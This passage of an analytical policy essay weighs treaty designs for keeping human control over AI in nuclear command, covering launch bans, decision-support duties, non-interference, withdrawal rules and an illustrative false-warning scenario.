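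The United States, Britain and France have already accepted a softer version. In their 2022 paper, as Su and colleagues point out, they promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action", but they did not say how much time that is. India might accept a specific minimum. It has sponsored an annual UN resolution against hair-trigger alerts since 1998, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India also promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so it has less need to fire before an attack lands.

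The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that the Netherlands launched at the first REAIM summit, looks at military AI more broadly. The title of its 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, refers to the idea that engineers should build responsibility into a system from the start. For nuclear command, this would favour duties on design and testing over a rule that applies only at launch.

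States could check few of these duties on each other's territory without opening their intelligence systems to one another, so the treaty would depend mostly on national audits and published reports. The United States and China would have the most software to restrict. Russia, which relies on launch on warning, would lose the most under the rule on time.

### A non-interference treaty

Of the three designs, only the widest addresses the danger that someone else could blind or deceive a state's warning system. It would also reduce the pressure to launch on warning.

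The closest existing proposal is the *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. It grew out of four roundtables between 2022 and 2024, attended by political, military and technical experts from all of the P5 who were not negotiating for their governments. Under the framework, the P5 would promise not to manipulate data in one another's command systems, spread "poisoned" training data that teaches a model errors, or launch cyberattacks on NC3 or crisis hotlines. They would also avoid any AI that could start a pre-emptive strike because it predicted an attack. At home, each would keep the launch command disconnected from warning and decision-support software, and back up any AI warning with another source.

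Rivals have agreed to something like this before. In the 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, the United States and the Soviet Union promised that their forces would not interfere with each other's command networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment. Su and colleagues suggest this agreement and the 1972 naval agreement as models. The 1989 agreement applied in peacetime and to forces operating near each other, which made it much easier to accept than a ban that also applied in war.

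In wartime, the main difficulty is equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. Protecting the American satellites that both use would bar China from attacking an important part of American communications during a war over Taiwan, but excluding them would leave out one of the most important links in a nuclear crisis. Ukraine, whose drones have damaged Russian warning radars, would hardly agree to protect those radars while Russian missiles were landing on its cities. Su and colleagues add that Japan and other American allies may develop weapons against enemy command systems if they come to doubt American protection.

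A violation would also be hard to prove. A hacker who breaks into a network to spy uses much the same methods as one who intends sabotage, and a third party could carry out an attack to provoke a war between two others. Tracking submarines raises a similar problem. In December 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States tested AI that processes sonar data to help find Chinese submarines. A treaty that banned only attacks would allow such tracking, although China might fear it as much as the attack that could follow.

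### What each clause has to settle

An agreement could define *human control* formally or substantively. A formal definition requires only that a person give the order, while a substantive one requires meaningful control, including a real chance to refuse. In the talks on autonomous weapons, many states have favoured a substantive definition. According to Su and colleagues, a 2024 UN report lists the ability to exercise judgement, change the mission and switch the system off. But Russia said in those talks that discussing "forms and degrees of human involvement" was inappropriate, and Britain wanted involvement to vary with the weapon and the situation.

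More nuclear-armed states accept a broad promise than this dispute suggests. According to Kimball, the Trump administration told the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. Pakistan has made no such promise of its own, but it endorsed the 2024 REAIM text, which repeats the American, British and French wording of 2022. Drafters could avoid much of the argument by using the formal definition in the launch ban and covering information and time in separate articles, so that each state could see exactly what it was accepting.

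The *scope* should depend on what a system does rather than how it is built. Su and colleagues warn that limits based on technical characteristics would soon be out of date. A treaty that applied only to "artificial intelligence" would also miss a launcher made from sensors and simple switches, like the fully automatic version of Perimeter that Soviet designers abandoned. The wording "any automated process" would cover both AI and these simpler systems.

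The most sensitive clause covers what happens if a country's leaders are killed. With no exception for this case, an enemy that killed a president might escape retaliation, so no nuclear-armed state would sign. An exception that let machines take over would permit the kind of system the treaty was meant to ban. A sensible treaty would let leaders pass their authority to other people in advance. Britain already does something like this. Each prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, who open them only if they conclude that the government has been destroyed. Perimeter would comply if the officers in its bunker are free to refuse. The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin want would not comply, because software would decide when to carry out a choice the president had made in peacetime.

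*Reporting* can be public, confidential among the parties, or addressed to a group of experts. Kimball prefers a standing group of governmental experts that would question military officials. The Future of Life Institute's framework would have the P5 publish their doctrines on AI in nuclear command, but calls demands for open algorithms possibly "utopian". China rejects uniform standards of openness, but it might accept a common list of questions if each state chose how much detail to give. A fixed annual date would help, since India and Pakistan have kept up their yearly exchange of nuclear site lists through several crises.

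For *consultation after incidents*, a reasonable threshold is to require a message whenever a false warning changes the readiness of nuclear forces. Reporting every software fault would expose weaknesses to a rival, and reporting only disasters would be too late. The rival may have seen the change in readiness anyway, as Moscow could have seen American fighters taking off in 1979, so the message would explain the change without revealing much. Such a clause would also cover false warnings from a state's own software, which the 1971 accident agreement does not. The US and China could send these messages through their new incident channel.

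The treaty also needs a way to *change with technology*. Su and colleagues propose two tiers, a fixed general principle and a set of red lines for particular systems, which states can update. In a treaty, the principle would go in the main text and the red lines in an annex. Requiring consensus to change the annex could let one state block every update, while majority voting might bind Russia or China to a rule it had voted against. In shipping and other technical treaties, a common solution is for a change to take effect after a set period, except for states that object.

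For *entry into force*, suppose each of the nine nuclear-armed states had an independent 60 per cent chance of ratifying:

| Condition for the treaty to take effect | Chance of meeting it |
|---|---|
| All nine ratify | 1% |
| The United States, Russia and China ratify | 22% |
| Any three of the nine ratify | 97% |

The last condition is easy to meet, but France, Britain and India could meet it and still leave every pair of nuclear rivals with nothing binding them both beyond their own promises. A better version would let each state ratify on condition that named rivals do the same. India could name China and Pakistan, and Pakistan could name India. Once all the conditions set by a group of states were met, the treaty would take effect for the whole group on the same day, so no state would have to go first.

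This treaty should differ most from earlier nuclear treaties in its rules on withdrawal, because a government could reconnect a launch program much faster than it could build missiles. Under an article of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that Finke quotes, if a treaty does not mention withdrawal, a state generally has no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Great powers would probably refuse to sign on those terms. Finke's survey of treaties includes a useful alternative from the 2017 nuclear ban. A state can leave the ban on 12 months' notice, but if it is party to an armed conflict when the notice period expires, it remains bound until the conflict ends. That rule would apply in wartime, when an automated launcher is most tempting. Russia would surely object, because it could not leave while it was fighting in Ukraine.

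These choices could produce a core obligation like the following. It is an illustration written for this discussion, and no government has proposed it:

> *No Party shall build, test, connect or use any automated system that can decide to launch a nuclear weapon, choose a target for one after launch, or send a launch order, unless a person with lawful authority first decides to launch, after the event to which the launch responds, and performs a physical act without which the order cannot go out. This duty applies at all times, including during armed conflict and after the loss of a Party's leadership. A Party may give this authority in advance to other people, but never to a machine.*

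The words "build, test, connect" apply the duty in peacetime, before a crisis. The "physical act" gives inspectors something to look at. "After the event" excludes a launch that a president chose years earlier and a computer later triggered. But a state that plans to strike first is not responding to an event, so the drafters would have to decide whether to cover first strikes separately. Some states without nuclear weapons would object to any wording that seemed to allow first strikes.

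### Six minutes to decide

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, complains in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war. An invented scenario shows how much the choice of design matters.

During a crisis, an AI warning system in state A falsely reports, with 97 per cent confidence, that state B has launched missiles. Because the missiles would land soon, A's president has six minutes to decide. The screen shows one option, a strike on B's missile silos. An aide reads it aloud, the president approves it, and an officer turns the switch that sends the order.

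| Design | Did A breach it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Launch ban | No | A person with authority decided, after the warning |
| Decision-support treaty | Probably | The number of sources, the time allowed and the options shown |
| Non-interference treaty | Probably, and another state may have too | The same points, and whether somebody planted the false signal |

A did not breach the launch ban under a formal definition of human control, even though the machine identified the threat, set the deadline and recommended the response. Under a substantive definition, A's critics could argue that the president had no real choice, while A's lawyers would reply that he could have refused.

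Under the decision-support treaty, A broke the rules if it had no independent source of warning, or if the treaty set a minimum decision time of ten minutes. If the treaty promised only "sufficient time", the parties would argue over whether A had complied. Showing a single option would be a breach if the treaty required software to always display the option to wait. That rule would be easy to add, since it requires no new sensors and reveals no secrets.

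The duty to use independent sources would probably have helped most. "97 per cent confidence" sounds as if there is a 3 per cent chance of error, but it may mean something quite different. Suppose the system recognises 97 per cent of real attacks and wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless signals, and that even in this crisis only 1 signal in 1,000 comes from an attack. Out of 1,000 signals, it will flag the real attack and about 30 harmless ones. The chance that this warning is real is

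(0.97 × 0.001) / (0.97 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.999) ≈ 3%.

If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 51 per cent. A third such report raises it to 97 per cent. If the second sensor reports nothing, the chance falls back to 1 in 1,000. These figures hold only if the sensors fail for different reasons.

Under the non-interference treaty, the cause of the signal also matters. If B or another member of the treaty planted it, that state broke the treaty too. If sunlight caused it, no state broke this treaty. If a terrorist group or a state outside the treaty planted it, A was attacked through its own software but has no treaty member to accuse of a breach.

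No verdict would matter much after a nuclear strike, so the agreement's duties would have to work beforehand, by making A install a second sensor and change the screen. An auditor could find both the lack of a second sensor and the problem with the screen during a routine inspection.

### Small steps, or a substitute for a treaty?

Most current proposals start with something less than a treaty. Under the Future of Life Institute's framework, the P5 leaders would first declare that people remain responsible for nuclear decisions, as a follow-up to their joint statement of January 2022. Their officials would then work out common terms, for example by adding AI to the P5's existing glossary of nuclear terms. Other nuclear-armed states would join later, and eventually there would be a global instrument.

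Supporters of dialogue argue that rivals cannot write a law about terms they have never discussed. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the United States and China to develop "a habit of talking" before they need one. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, also considers their dialogue as a way to build confidence. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expects the two sides to exchange methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of AI, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would at least give officials a reason to ask what that phrase means.

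Environmental law offers an encouraging precedent. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, states promised to study the ozone layer and cooperate, without having to cut emissions. Two years later they agreed on binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. But Finke points out that ozone loss was slow and AI is developing quickly. He would therefore restrict advanced AI from the start and settle the conditions for relaxing those limits later.

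Critics think non-binding promises take the place of treaties, because a leader who has signed a statement can claim to have dealt with the problem, and the pressure to do more fades. Events since 2022 give this view some support. The United States dropped the sentence on nuclear weapons from its declaration in 2023. The written promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima led to no definitions, and the understanding in Shenzhen two years later was broader but unwritten. Two specialists quoted by Su and colleagues say that promises of human control without benchmarks offer "little more than an illusion of safety". Kimball also argues that national policies, which can change, are not enough.

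The other common worry is that promises of human control make some nuclear strikes seem acceptable. This applies to a binding launch ban at least as much as to a statement, so it is a reason to word the preamble carefully rather than to prefer one over the other.

Some invented numbers show where the disagreement lies. Suppose governments that tried for a treaty immediately had a 10 per cent chance of getting one. On the gradual path, they would have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing on a statement, then a 50 per cent chance of agreeing on definitions, then a 40 per cent chance of a treaty, which makes 16 per cent overall. If the statement made leaders complacent and the last figure dropped to 20 per cent, the overall chance would be 8 per cent, lower than if they had tried for a treaty immediately.

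The gradual path could still be the better choice, because it has a 72 per cent chance of producing a statement without a treaty. If a treaty is worth 10 and a statement 1, the gradual path is worth 0.08 × 10 + 0.72 × 1 = 1.52, compared with 1 for the direct attempt. The two paths are equally good when a statement is worth about 0.3. Critics who think a statement gives the public false confidence would value it below zero, and on that assumption they are right to prefer the direct attempt.

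The case for gradual steps is much stronger for decision support than for a launch ban. On decision support, governments have not agreed on what counts as a proper test or an independent source, and they need time to work that out. A launch ban needs few new terms, and most of the nine nuclear-armed states have already accepted its central idea, so another statement of principle would add little. India said in October 2026 that it wants disarmament to proceed step by step within a universal and non-discriminatory framework, which suggests it would want a part in both efforts from the start. If the great powers do issue another statement first, they could meet some of the critics' objection by naming a group to draft the definitions and setting a date for the binding text, neither of which the Lima statement did.
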